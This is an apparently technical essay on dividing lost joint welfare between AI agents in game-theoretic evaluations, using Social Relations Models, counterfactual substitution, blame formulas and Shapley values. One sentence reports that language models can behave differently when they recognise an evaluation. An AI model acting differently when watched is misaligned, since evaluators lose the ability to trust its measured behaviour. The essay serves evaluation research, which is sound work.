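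A harder test is to predict R and T's loss from the other five pairs. Those five fit exactly if P and Q each contribute 1, R contributes 3 and T contributes 5, where the contributions include the mean. This predicts a loss of 8 for R and T, but they lost 14, so the pair effect is 6, three times the earlier estimate. The earlier estimate was lower because R's and T's agent effects included part of their joint loss. In general, leaving a pair out multiplies its estimated pair effect by (n − 1)/(n − 3), which is 3 for four agents and about 1.01 for 197. Anyone who wants to hold R or T responsible for the 14 should leave that pair out when estimating their agent effects, as with Stag and Hare's loss of 8.

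In the Stag Hunt table, the mean is 4.67, Stag's effect is −3, Hare's is +3, and Bold and Cautious both have 0. Bold and Cautious's joint loss of 8 is the mean plus a pair effect of 3.33, so the clash is no longer attributed to either agent. But Stag and Hare also have a pair effect of 3.33, because among four agents the pair effect for any two always equals the pair effect for the other two. P and Q have +2 for the same reason. More agents are needed to tell which of the two pairs is unusual.

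Adding effects can also produce impossible predictions. If the evaluator leaves out Bold and Cautious's own result, the model predicts a loss of −2 for that pair, but a loss can't be negative. Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a pair reaches a deal, have the same problem. *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (2019) presents a version of the model for these outcomes. It adds the effects on a hidden continuous scale, and the outcome is a yes if the total is zero or higher.

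### When each agent has its own payoff

Psychologists have faced the same problem with people. David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed the Social Relations Model in the late 1970s, as Kenny (2021) recounts, to separate what a person does with everybody from what that person does with somebody in particular. Each pair yields two scores in this model, one for each member, and the scores usually differ. Applied to payoffs, with uᵢⱼ as what agent i receives when it meets agent j, the model is

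uᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ.

The actor effect αᵢ measures how well agent i does for itself across partners. The partner effect βⱼ measures how well others do when they meet agent j. The relationship effect γᵢⱼ is what agent i receives from agent j beyond what those two effects predict. It is directional, so γᵢⱼ and γⱼᵢ can differ. *Social Relations Modeling Information* (Kenny, 1998) gives the example that Sandy may trust Mark more than he trusts her.

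Actor and partner effects can differ greatly in size. *Understanding Group Effects Using the Co-Partner Design* (Kenny, 2023) extended the model to larger groups and applied it to 45 golfers who played in 432 teams over 58 days. Differences between the golfers explained 68.7% of the variation in individual points, while the identity of their teammates explained 0.1%. Kenny, who was one of the golfers, ranked 16th of the 45 as an actor and 38th as a partner, but the second ranking means almost nothing because there was so little partner variance.

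He could separate the two effects only because each golfer had an individual score and played in many teams. A shortfall is a single number for the pair. In terms of the payoffs, it is

Lᵢⱼ = Wmax − uᵢⱼ − uⱼᵢ = (Wmax − 2μ) − (αᵢ + βᵢ) − (αⱼ + βⱼ) − (γᵢⱼ + γⱼᵢ).

Agent i's actor and partner effects appear only as a sum, so its agent effect on the shortfall is −(αᵢ + βᵢ). No number of partners or runs can recover the two terms from shortfalls alone. With the payoffs, the evaluator can estimate them separately. For a round robin of four, the actor effect is 1.125 times the agent's own average payoff, plus 0.375 times its partners' average payoff, minus 1.5 times the overall mean. Swapping the two averages gives the partner effect. The Stag Hunt table then splits as follows:

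| Agent | Average own payoff | Average payoff of its partners | Actor effect | Partner effect | Agent effect on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3.33 | 4.00 | +1.25 | +1.75 | −3 |
| Hare | 2.00 | 1.33 | −1.25 | −1.75 | +3 |
| Bold | 2.33 | 3.00 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Cautious | 3.00 | 2.33 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

More than half of Hare's +3 consists of what its partners fail to earn. Bold and Cautious have the same agent effect, but Bold does slightly worse for itself and slightly better for its partners, while Cautious does the reverse. In a game with more room for exploitation, an agent could take 2 extra units from every partner and still have an agent effect of 0, because αᵢ = +2 and βᵢ = −2 cancel.

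Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, calls the correlation between actor and partner effects generalized reciprocity. For payoffs, a positive correlation means that agents who earn more also leave more for others, so they probably differ in how much value they help create. If the correlation is strongly negative, the agents differ mainly in how much they take, and agent effects on the shortfall from the Pareto frontier may be almost zero even though the agents behave very differently.

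When roles are fixed, so that every seller meets every buyer but sellers never meet one another, the evaluator can estimate separate effects for sellers and buyers. Kenny calls this a block design, and each side needs at least two members. The design allows comparisons among sellers and among buyers, but it can't show that the sellers as a group cause more of the loss than the buyers, because adding 1 to every seller's effect and subtracting 1 from every buyer's would leave all the predictions unchanged.

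### Evidence from human negotiators

Most of the evidence on how much of a result is due to the individual comes from studies of people. *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard, describes a round-robin study by Hillary Anger Elfenbein, Jared Curhan and colleagues. Nearly 150 MBA students, in groups of four or five, negotiated with every other member of their group, using a different simulation each time, such as a merger or the purchase of a car. Consistent differences between individuals explained 46% of the variation in performance.

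That 46% is a share of individual scores, not of lost joint gains. A negotiator can score well by helping to create value or by claiming more of it. In the same study, according to the Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, highly intelligent students created more value than others but claimed slightly less for themselves, so intelligence had no significant effect on their own performance. Their scores therefore did not show that they would have been good partners. The remaining 54% mixes pair effects with differences between simulations and with luck, because each pair met only once, in a different simulation from those of its members' other meetings.

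Separating pair effects from luck would require the same two people to negotiate again without remembering the first time. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, used twins instead, recruiting 124 pairs at a festival in Twinsburg, Ohio. Washington University in St. Louis' *Twin peeks* (2018) describes how four sets of twins at a time split between two tents. In each tent, half of the negotiators sold fictional used furniture to the others, for cash prizes of $1 to $20. Whenever two people negotiated in one tent, their twins negotiated with each other in the second tent. If one person found an opponent unusually hard to deal with and the twin had the same trouble with the opponent's twin, the researchers could treat the shared difficulty as a pair effect.

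Pair effects explained more of the variation in economic outcomes than individual differences did. For subjective outcomes, individual differences explained more than twice as much as pair effects. Twins are imperfect copies, so some real pair effects were probably counted as error.

The economic outcomes were again individual payoffs. The negotiation was distributive, so the parties divided a fixed amount and one side's gain was the other's loss. If i does unusually well against j, then j does equally badly against i, and γᵢⱼ + γⱼᵢ = 0. Payoffs can therefore show a large relationship effect even when there is no pair effect on the shortfall. Joint gains could vary only when the two sides failed to agree, which happened in 5% of cases.

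The third study, *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners* (Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft, 2023), measured behaviour rather than payoffs or joint gains. People in groups of four took turns negotiating with each other, and the researchers coded how they behaved. The study found extensive actor effects (people behaved consistently across partners) and moderate partner effects (they drew consistent behaviour from their partners). Negotiators also behaved similarly to their counterparts within a given pair. Much of the harshness in a bargaining transcript may therefore be a reaction to the other side, which makes the transcript weaker evidence about either negotiator's disposition.

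*Individual differences in negotiation* (Elfenbein, 2021) lists five ways the traits of two negotiators interact. People select each other, form expectations of each other, trigger behaviour in each other, reciprocate or complement what the other does, and respond differently to the same behaviour. A round robin rules out selection because every agent meets every other agent. The other four could produce pair effects between software agents.

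None of these three studies reports how much of a joint shortfall is attributable to individuals. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein's meta-analysis, *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, treats joint economic value as a separate outcome and finds that many individual traits predict negotiation outcomes. But such traits make up only part of an agent effect, because agents can also differ in unmeasured ways. For language models, *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) fits a related statistical model with an effect for each agent, but its outcome is how far an agent moves its neighbours' beliefs. An evaluator of AI agents therefore has little choice but to estimate the shares from the agents' own results.

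### Repeated runs and clustered errors

Software agents don't need twins. The evaluator can clear their memories and run the same pair again. For run k, the model becomes

Lᵢⱼₖ = m + aᵢ + aⱼ + pᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ,

where eᵢⱼₖ is the part that changes from one run to the next. With one run per pair, only the sum of p and e is visible. As Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, explains, most of the error then ends up in the relationship variance. Suppose single runs of each pair among P, Q, R and T vary with a standard deviation of 3. From one run per pair, noise alone would give the estimated pair effects a standard deviation of 1.73, and R and T's +2 would be unremarkable. Averaging 25 runs reduces it to 0.35, and the +2 would then be hard to dismiss as noise.

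The new runs have to be independent. Agents that remember earlier runs are playing one repeated game, and rerunning a deterministic program with the same random seed produces the same result. All pairs should also play the same scenarios. Otherwise, a pair could score badly just because its scenarios were harder.

Pair effects also mix into the estimated agent effects when each agent has few partners, and further runs don't solve this problem. Kenny illustrates it with a table of six people, where the estimated actor effects have a variance of 1.772. Treating the same data as groups of five raises the variance to 1.894, and treating them as groups of four raises it to 2.112, because an average over fewer partners contains more of the peculiarities of each pairing. Kenny's correction estimates the variance for an unlimited number of partners and gives 1.306 for all three group sizes.

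The same idea applies to shortfalls. The effects of P, Q, R and T have a variance of 38/3 = 12.67. The pair effects have a variance of 12/2 = 6, because only two of them can vary freely. The leakage is 6/(n − 2) = 6/2 = 3, and subtracting this from 12.67 leaves 9.67. Agent effects then explain 2 × 9.67/(2 × 9.67 + 6), or 76%, of the variation between pairs, down from 86%.

In the Stag Hunt table, the correction turns an agent variance of 6 into −2.33. A variance can't be negative, but an estimate of one can be when the true value is close to zero, and Kenny reports that the usual practice is to treat such estimates as zero. Among these four agents, Hare's pairs do lose more. But the estimate means that four agents are too few to show that a fifth, drawn from the same source, would follow the pattern.

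Standard errors go wrong for a related reason. *A dynamic social relations model for clustered longitudinal dyadic data* points out that everyone in a round robin belongs to several pairs, so the results are correlated in a complicated way. If each pair of P, Q, R and T plays 100 times and its result never varies, how precisely do these 600 runs estimate the mean loss in the population that the four agents came from?

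- Treating all 600 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.16.
- Treating each pair as one observation gives 1.71, because the 100 runs of a pair share its pair effect.
- Allowing for shared agents as well gives 3.27.

The last figure is the square root of 4 × 9.67/4 + 2 × 6/12. The first term reflects the sampling of agents and the second the sampling of pairs. R, for instance, is in half of the six pairs, so if R is unusually bad, half of the data are too high. Clustering by pair corrects only for repeated runs, so correcting for this overlap requires clustering by agent. One practical method is to leave out each agent in turn, together with all its pairs, and see how much the result changes, though any such method is rough with only four agents.

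T's effect exceeds R's by 2, but pair effects with a variance of 6 give that difference a standard error of about 2.45. If P and Q are only a sample of the partners that R and T might meet, the table does not show that T is worse than R.

### How the population changes the scores

An agent's effect depends on the other agents in the pool, and the most serious mistake is to read it as a property of the agent alone. Suppose that in the clash of conventions three agents follow rule A and one follows rule B. The three pairs in which both agents follow rule A lose 0 each, and the three mixed pairs lose 5 each, so the mean loss is 2.5. The lone agent's average loss is 5, and its effect is 1.5 × (5 − 2.5) = +3.75. The other agents each have an average loss of 1.67 and an effect of −1.25.

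The model fits perfectly, with no pair effects. It predicts a loss of 2.5 − 1.25 − 1.25 = 0 for two agents on rule A and 2.5 − 1.25 + 3.75 = 5 for a mixed pair, which match the actual losses. An evaluator who took a good fit as proof that losses follow individuals would conclude that the agent not on rule A is defective, but the only unusual thing about it is that the other agents all use a different rule.

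| Agents on rule A | Agents on rule B | Effect of each A agent | Effect of each B agent | Squared variation explained by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −1.25 | +3.75 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | −0.67 | +1.00 | 17% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 3 | +3.75 | −1.25 | 100% |

Adding a second agent on rule B cuts the first rule-B agent's score from 3.75 to 1. With two agents on each rule, all four have an agent effect of zero, and the whole pattern appears in the pair effects, which are −3.33 for pairs that share a rule and +1.67 for pairs that don't. Only the number of agents on each rule changes between rows, while the policies and the loss for each combination of rules stay the same.

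A larger population does not help if the imbalance remains. With 99 agents on rule A and one on rule B, the fit is still perfect and the lone agent's effect is +4.95. More runs would only make the estimate more precise.

Self-play can expose the mistake. In the population of three and one, the model predicts that two copies of the lone agent would lose 2.5 + 3.75 + 3.75 = 10 units, twice the amount available to divide, but they would lose nothing. Two copies of Hare would lose 6, so Hare's bad results do not come merely from being in a minority. An evaluator who suspects a clash of conventions can also change the proportions of the partners and recompute the effects. If an agent's effect changes sign, as it does between the first and last rows of the table, it reflects the other agents in the tournament more than the agent's own competence.

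The lone agent's score is still useful. If 99% of the partners it will meet follow rule A, its owner has good reason to change its rule, and the +4.95 fairly indicates what will happen otherwise. The score can guide the choice of remedy in that particular population, but using it to measure disposition or fault would penalise the agent for other people's choices.

Comparing agents with the population can also hide a bad policy. Four agents that always hunt hare lose 6 in every pair, so the mean is 6 and every agent effect and pair effect is zero. Because an effect of zero means only that an agent does as well or as badly as the others, the evaluator should publish the effects with the mean, the list of partners, and how often each partner appeared.

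## Replacing one agent in a given pair

An agent effect describes how an agent performs across a population, but someone explaining the 14 units that R and T lost together usually wants to know how much less this pair would have lost with a different agent in place of R or T. To measure this by substitution, the evaluator replaces one agent with a reference policy, keeps the other agent's policy fixed, runs the pair again and compares the losses.

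Let π₁ and π₂ be the two agents' policies, ρ₁ and ρ₂ the reference policies, and L(π₁, π₂) the average welfare that a pair loses. The removable shortfalls are

Δ1 = L(π₁, π₂) − L(ρ₁, π₂),

Δ2 = L(π₁, π₂) − L(π₁, ρ₂),

Δ = L(π₁, π₂) − L(ρ₁, ρ₂).

Δ1 is the reduction in the loss L from replacing agent 1 with the reference policy, Δ2 is the reduction from replacing agent 2, and Δ is the reduction from replacing both. A negative value means that the reference policy did worse than the agent it replaced. The best feasible welfare is the same in every L, so it cancels and Δ1 equals the rise in welfare. An evaluator can therefore measure all three without knowing where the frontier lies, and needs the frontier only to calculate the remaining loss.

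### Running the substitution

Keeping the partner's policy fixed is different from repeating its recorded actions. Suppose agent 1 always defects in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, while agent 2 plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying its partner's previous move. The evaluator replaces agent 1 with a policy that always cooperates.

| Run | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff | Welfare lost | Δ1 |
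|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 14 | 9 | 37 | |
| Replacement against agent 2's recorded actions | 3 | 48 | 9 | 28 |
| Replacement against agent 2's policy | 30 | 30 | 0 | 37 |

The recording contains nine defections that agent 2 made only because agent 1 had defected. Replaying them gives the wrong Δ1 and suggests that agent 1 would have scored 11 points fewer by cooperating, when it would have scored 16 more.

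Keeping a software agent's policy fixed means using the same model, prompt and settings, and restoring its memory to its starting state. An agent that learns during the interaction should learn afresh in the new run, because its learning rule is part of its policy. A person's memory can't be reset, so the evaluator would need a model of that person. That model may be as unrealistic as the imitator of human negotiators that accepted almost any offer.

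As in a round robin, the original and the replacement should face the same scenarios in the same role. Each Δ is a difference between two averages, so it is noisier than either average. If single runs have a standard deviation of 3, then 25 runs before the replacement and 25 after give Δ1 a standard error of 0.85.

The evaluator needs no new runs for R and T because the round robin already contains them. The losses below use P and Q as the reference population.

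| Replacement | Pairs that result | Average loss | Removed from the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | R and T | 14 | |
| R | P and T, Q and T | 6 | Δ1 = 8 |
| T | P and R, Q and R | 4 | Δ2 = 10 |
| Both | P and Q | 2 | Δ = 12 |

The last 2 units remain because the reference pair, P and Q, loses them too. A better reference pair might not lose them, so they are unexplained only relative to P and Q.

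Δ1 and Δ2 add up to 18, but replacing both agents removes only 12. The additive model explains the difference. Replacing R with P or Q lowers the agent effect in that position by 5, from +2 to −3, and the pair effect by 3, from +2 to −1. Replacing T lowers the agent effect by 7 and the pair effect by 3. Δ1 and Δ2 therefore each include 3 units that belong to the combination, and the evaluator cannot use either as a share of the loss without first adopting a rule for the overlap. The next section covers this rule.

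Evaluators should replace each agent in turn, even when one seems clearly at fault. In experiments reported in *New paper on counterfactual thoughts about cooperation in social dilemmas*, Pighin, Byrne and Tentori asked players of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken how things could have turned out differently. The players tended to imagine the other player making a different decision. If the owners of two agents think the same way, each will propose replacing only the other's agent.

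### Four reference policies

Much of the result depends on what replaces the removed agent. Four replacements are common enough to compare, and the result means something different for each.

- The welfare-maximising response to the actual partner: how much could anyone have saved in this place, with this partner?
- A fixed cooperative policy: what would have happened if the agent had done its part in a good joint outcome?
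- The response of a purely self-interested agent: did the agent do better or worse for the pair than selfishness would have done?
- A draw from a population: how does the agent compare with whatever would ordinarily have been there?

The next table applies them to the small games. In each row the evaluator replaces agent 1 and keeps agent 2. In the last column's population, half the agents always take one of the game's two actions and half always take the other.

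| Agent 1 and agent 2 | Loss | Welfare-maximising response | Fixed cooperative policy | Self-interested response | Population draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Hare | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Hare, Stag | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Hare, Hare | 6 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Defect, Defect | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Cooperate, Defect | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Defect, Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Different rules | 5 | 5 | 0 or 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

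In the first row, a stag hunter paired with a hare hunter produces welfare 8 below the maximum. Replacing the stag hunter with a fixed Stag policy changes nothing, so Δ1 = 0. Replacing it with the welfare-maximising response to a hare hunter, which is to hunt hare as well, raises welfare from 2 to 4, so Δ1 = 2. Δ1 therefore depends on the choice of replacement, even though the agent's behaviour is the same in both calculations.

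### The welfare-maximising response and what the agent knew

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) uses this reference to define an agent's marginal inefficiency as the best return the group could get if only that agent changed its policy, minus the actual return. The difference can't be negative, because the agent's current policy is one of the candidates. In a large game, though, training may find only a fairly good response, which makes the estimate of Δ1 too low.

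Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that all agents receive the same reward, so the response that is best for the group is also best for the agent in question. When agents' payoffs differ, the best response for the group may not be the best for the agent, as with a defector. Using the formula in such games requires the further assumption that it is reasonable to judge each agent by total welfare.

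Replacing both agents also needs care. The best response to Hare is Hare and the best response to Stag is Stag, so inserting both responses at once only swaps the hunters' choices, and the pair still loses 8. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by choosing the replacements jointly, as though one planner controlled both agents. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that in a game with a common payoff, a single planner has the same optimal value as the best joint policy, but this does not show that agents acting independently would reach it. A Δ of 8 for the two hunters may therefore measure an improvement that no two separate agents could be expected to find.

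The stag hunter may not deserve blame for wasting 2 units, because it didn't know that its partner would hunt hare. Suppose it reasonably believed that the partner would choose stag with probability q. The pair's expected welfare was then 2 + 8q if the agent hunted stag and 4 − 2q if it hunted hare, so stag was the better choice for the pair whenever q exceeded 0.2. If q was 0.5, a reference policy with the same information would also have hunted stag, so the agent's removable shortfall falls to 0.

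An agent's actual beliefs are a poor standard for judging it if it formed them carelessly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe a doctor who sincerely believes a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warning that came with it. They would judge him by the probabilities he should have had after reading it. An evaluator can similarly give the reference policy everything the agent observed or could easily have found out, and nothing else.

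Not knowing the partner becomes a weaker excuse as an interaction goes on. Suppose the hunters meet ten times, and agent 1 hunts stag every time while its partner never does. Together they lose 80. Replacing agent 1 with a policy that knew the partner in advance, and so always hunted hare, would remove 20 of that loss. A policy that started with stag and then copied its partner would remove 18, so not knowing the partner in advance accounts for only 2 of the 20.

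Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, set a stricter condition. An agent is blameable only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome, knew that it had one, and knew which strategy it was. Under the last requirement, neither agent is blameable in a single round of the clash of conventions, because each may know that one of the two rules would match its partner's but have no way to tell which. The welfare-maximising response removes all 5 units, but choosing it requires the information they lacked.

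### A fixed cooperative policy and the partner's reaction

A fixed policy is attractive as a norm because designers can learn it in advance, without knowing the partner. It does require someone to decide what counts as cooperation. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a policy as cooperative if it forms a cooperative pair with at least one partner policy. Hunting stag qualifies because it forms such a pair with another stag hunter. But if cooperative pairs are those with the highest welfare, both rules in the clash of conventions also qualify, and inserting the wrong one leaves the whole loss of 5. The evaluator would then have to pick a convention, and the agent that already follows it would get the better score.

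Cooperative policies also differ in how much defection they tolerate. Suppose two agents defect against each other for ten rounds, leaving their joint payoff 40 points below the maximum of 60. Replacing agent 1 with an unconditional cooperator reduces this loss by 30 points but leaves agent 1 with 0 instead of 10. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects, so it reduces the loss by only 3 points and lowers agent 1's payoff by 1. Against a partner that responded to cooperation, both replacements could reach the full 60. The evaluator has to publish the policy itself, because most people would probably call either one "a cooperative agent".

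A reference policy of this kind may put the partner in situations it never otherwise meets. If T has only bargained with aggressive counterparts, it may respond erratically to a generous opening offer. The rerun still shows what T's program does, but a low Δ1 might then reflect T's unfamiliarity with such offers more than anything about R. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, language models can also behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, and the risk seems greatest in simulations that look very different from the settings where people now use such agents.

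One check is to compare what the partner observes after the replacement with what it observes in ordinary use. If most of the new runs contain offers that the partner rarely sees otherwise, a more typical reference will give a more reliable answer, even if it removes less of the loss. P and Q are reasonable references for R partly because T already meets them in the round robin.

### What a self-interested agent would have done

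In mixed-motive games, where the agents' interests partly conflict, an evaluator may want to credit an agent for being less selfish than it could have been. In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) measure cooperation by comparing what happened with what a self-interested actor would have brought about in similar circumstances, given how the other agents behave and within a chosen horizon of time and space.

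To compute it, they reduce the game to a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent in an environment that changes in response to its actions. The model assumes that the environment's rules don't depend on the agent's policy. As *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) explains, a game with several agents has no single optimal policy, because each agent's best response depends on the policies of the others. Fixing the partner's policy π₂ removes that difficulty by making the partner part of the environment. In each state s, and for each action a₁ open to agent 1, the evaluator averages over what the partner might do:

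r(s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × u₁(s, a₁, a₂),

p(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂).

Both sums run over the partner's actions a₂. The first gives agent 1's expected payoff, and the second gives the probability of each next state s′. If the partner remembers earlier moves, the state has to include what it remembers, which for tit-for-tat is only agent 1's last move. Ordinary planning methods then find the policy that maximises agent 1's expected payoff. If the evaluator replaces u₁ with the sum of both payoffs, the same calculation gives the welfare-maximising response.

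Barnett and colleagues applied their measure to varied behaviours in social dilemmas and in predator-prey environments from earlier research. They conclude that cooperation needs a clear definition, because judging it by eye, or even by some existing formal definitions, leads to errors.

The selfish agent's planning horizon can make a large difference. Suppose agent 1 cooperates in all ten rounds with a partner that plays tit-for-tat, so the pair loses nothing. A selfish agent that plans for all ten rounds would cooperate nine times and defect in the last, and the pair would lose 1 unit. A selfish agent that looks only one round ahead would defect every time, and the pair would lose 37. Agent 1's conduct is therefore worth either 1 or 37 units more than selfishness, depending on that horizon.

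In the table of small games, the exploited cooperator scores best by this standard. A selfish agent in its place would have raised the loss from 1 to 4, so Δ1 = −3. The stag hunter with an uncooperative partner scores badly, because a selfish agent that knew how the partner would play would have hunted hare and reduced the loss by 2. It would be strange to call the stag hunter less cooperative than a selfish agent for that reason, so the information given to the reference policy has to be limited here too.

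Comparing the self-interested response with the welfare-maximising one also helps to explain a loss. When a hare hunter meets a stag hunter, either response removes all 8 units, so the loss arose because the hare hunter misjudged its partner or played badly, not because of a conflict of interest. Under mutual defection, the welfare-maximising response removes 3 units and the self-interested response removes none, so the agent could have saved those 3 units only by acting against its own interest.

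### A draw from a population

If the replacement is drawn from a population, the evaluator doesn't have to decide what ideal conduct is. This method suits practical questions, such as whether a firm that rented R would have done better with one of the other agents on the market. The result is an average over the draws, so the evaluator should also look at the result of each draw. For example, suppose a hare hunter's partner hunts stag. Replacing the hare hunter with a draw from an even mix of stag and hare hunters reduces the pair's distance from the frontier by 4 on average, but each draw reduces it by either 8 or 0.

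As with agent effects, a population of hare hunters would make another hare hunter look acceptable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice a related difficulty with praise. Bob could have shot Tom, but nobody praises him for not doing so. They therefore measure praise against a default, the standard or expected thing to do, while for blame they consider every alternative the agent had. An evaluator who wants to credit agents for cooperation should likewise choose a plausible default as the reference, not an agent that sabotages everything.

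### The cost of the alternative

When both agents defect, either one could have cooperated alone only by lowering its own payoff by 1, so its owner may reasonably object if an evaluator treats Δ1 = 3 as a measure of how much the agent is at fault.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow for such objections with a discount. They compare the action an agent took with an alternative and compute

B = δ × (N − c)/N.

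Here δ is how much more likely the bad outcome was with the action taken than with the alternative, according to the beliefs the evaluator has chosen. The extra cost of the alternative is c, which is 0 if the alternative costs no more. N is larger than the cost of any action, and the larger it is, the less the cost counts. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest B over all its alternatives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but B is close to 0 when N is close to the cost of Bob giving up his life.

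A defector whose partner also defects could certainly have prevented mutual defection by cooperating, though this would have lowered its own payoff by 1. With δ = 1, its blameworthiness for that outcome is 0.5 if N is 2 and 0.9 if N is 10. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective and depends on the situation. Evaluators who use the formula should therefore show the results for several values of N.

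Blame is also specific to an outcome. In one of their examples, six people will die unless the agent pulls a lever. Pulling it can't help five of them, but reduces the sixth person's chance of death to 0.2. An agent that doesn't pull the lever has no blameworthiness for the five deaths and, if pulling it requires no sacrifice, 0.8 for the sixth. Similarly, a defector whose partner also defects could have saved 3 of the 4 lost units, and has no blame for the one that the pair would have lost anyway because the partner defected.

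An evaluator could put Δ1 in place of δ and discount the removable shortfall directly. This assumes that blame grows in proportion to lost welfare, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't take this step. With N = 4, each agent in mutual defection would score 3 × 3/4 = 2.25. A defector with a cooperating partner would score 1 × 2/4 = 0.5, because cooperating would have added 1 to welfare and reduced its own payoff from 5 to 3. The discount reflects the 2 points it would have given up, which it gained by exploiting its partner.

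This problem hardly arises when agents share a payoff, because an action that helps the group can't reduce the agent's own payoff, though it may take more effort. When agents have different interests, someone has to decide which losses count as a sacrifice. One option is to count only a drop below the payoff the agent could have guaranteed itself whatever its partner did, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating with a defector would still be a sacrifice of 1, since it yields 0. Cooperating with a cooperator yields 3 and would involve no sacrifice, so the exploiter's score would rise from 0.5 to 1.

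The highest B can also come from a partial sacrifice. Over ten rounds against a partner that always defects, each act of cooperation raises welfare by 3 and lowers the agent's own payoff by 1. If N is 12, cooperating in all ten rounds gives a discounted score of 30 × 2/12 = 5, but cooperating in six gives 18 × 6/12 = 9. The discounted score therefore compares the agent with one that cooperated about half the time, a standard few people would have thought of beforehand.

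A cutoff is simpler than a gradual discount. In *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Yew (2019) assign each action a level of sacrifice and each agent a limit on acceptable sacrifice. With a limit of 1, the mutual defector could have cooperated, and its removable shortfall is 3. With a limit of 0.9, its removable shortfall is 0. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019) reports the amount of sacrifice, so it would label the defector's blame with the 1 unit of sacrifice that prevention would have required. It cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan's suggestion that people deserve less blame for failing to prevent something when prevention requires more sacrifice.

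For most evaluations, it is probably enough to report Δ1 beside the change in the replaced agent's own payoff and let readers apply their own view of how much an agent should sacrifice. The welfare-maximising response raises the payoff of a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag by 3, and raises the payoff of an agent that gives up its rule in the clash by 2 or 3. It lowers a mutual defector's payoff by 1 and an exploiter's by 2.

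Neither number measures what an agent intended, so two agents can have the same Δ1 even if one meant to harm its partner and the other misread an offer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* that people judge whether someone helped or hindered by both the person's intention and the difference their action made.

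The discount formula also has a problem when no single agent could have changed the result. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, and all 100 do. Since each correctly believes that his own restraint would make almost no difference, his δ is close to 0, and so is his blameworthiness. Two stubborn hare hunters are in the same position, with Δ1 = Δ2 = 0 and Δ = 6.

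Friedenberg and Halpern respond by scoring the group first and including the cost of coordination in c. If the fishermen have no common language, that cost is very high and even the group deserves little blame. Suppose the hunters could have arranged to hunt stag by exchanging messages at a total cost of 1. With N = 4, their joint blameworthiness for missing the stag is 0.75. If they had no way to communicate or otherwise coordinate, their joint blameworthiness is 0, although replacing both of them would still have removed all 6 units.

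## Dividing the shortfall: the Shapley value and its alternatives

Replacing R alone removed 8 of the 14 units that R and T lost together, and replacing T alone removed 10, but replacing both removed only 12. The separate reductions overlap and add up to 18, so they can't serve as shares.

One way to remove the overlap is to replace the agents one after the other and measure how much the loss falls with each replacement.

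| Order of replacement | Counted for R | Counted for T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, then T | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| T, then R | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Average of the two orders | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Either order divides all 12 units, but R's part is 8 in one and 2 in the other. The Shapley value gives both orders equal weight and takes the average. Replacing agent 1 saves Δ1 if it goes first and Δ − Δ2 if agent 2 has already gone, so the shares are

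β1 = ½Δ1 + ½(Δ − Δ2),

β2 = ½Δ2 + ½(Δ − Δ1).

The agents' Shapley shares always add up to Δ, which is 12 here. R's share is ½ × 8 + ½ × (12 − 10) = 5, and T's is ½ × 10 + ½ × (12 − 8) = 7. The other 2 of the 14 units stay undivided.

These shares also equal the amounts by which the two replacements lowered the agent effects in the additive model. With only four agents, two under test and two references, the pair effects always cancel. In a larger population, part of a pair effect can end up in an agent's Shapley share.

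The formula can also be written as β1 = Δ1 + ½(Δ − Δ1 − Δ2), where the factor ½ reflects a judgment. For R and T the bracket is −6, so each agent's separate saving is reduced by 3. The 6 units are split equally because both orders are given equal weight, a choice that no further run could confirm. If T's owner had already agreed to replace T whatever happened to R, shares of 2 for R and 10 for T would describe the situation better.

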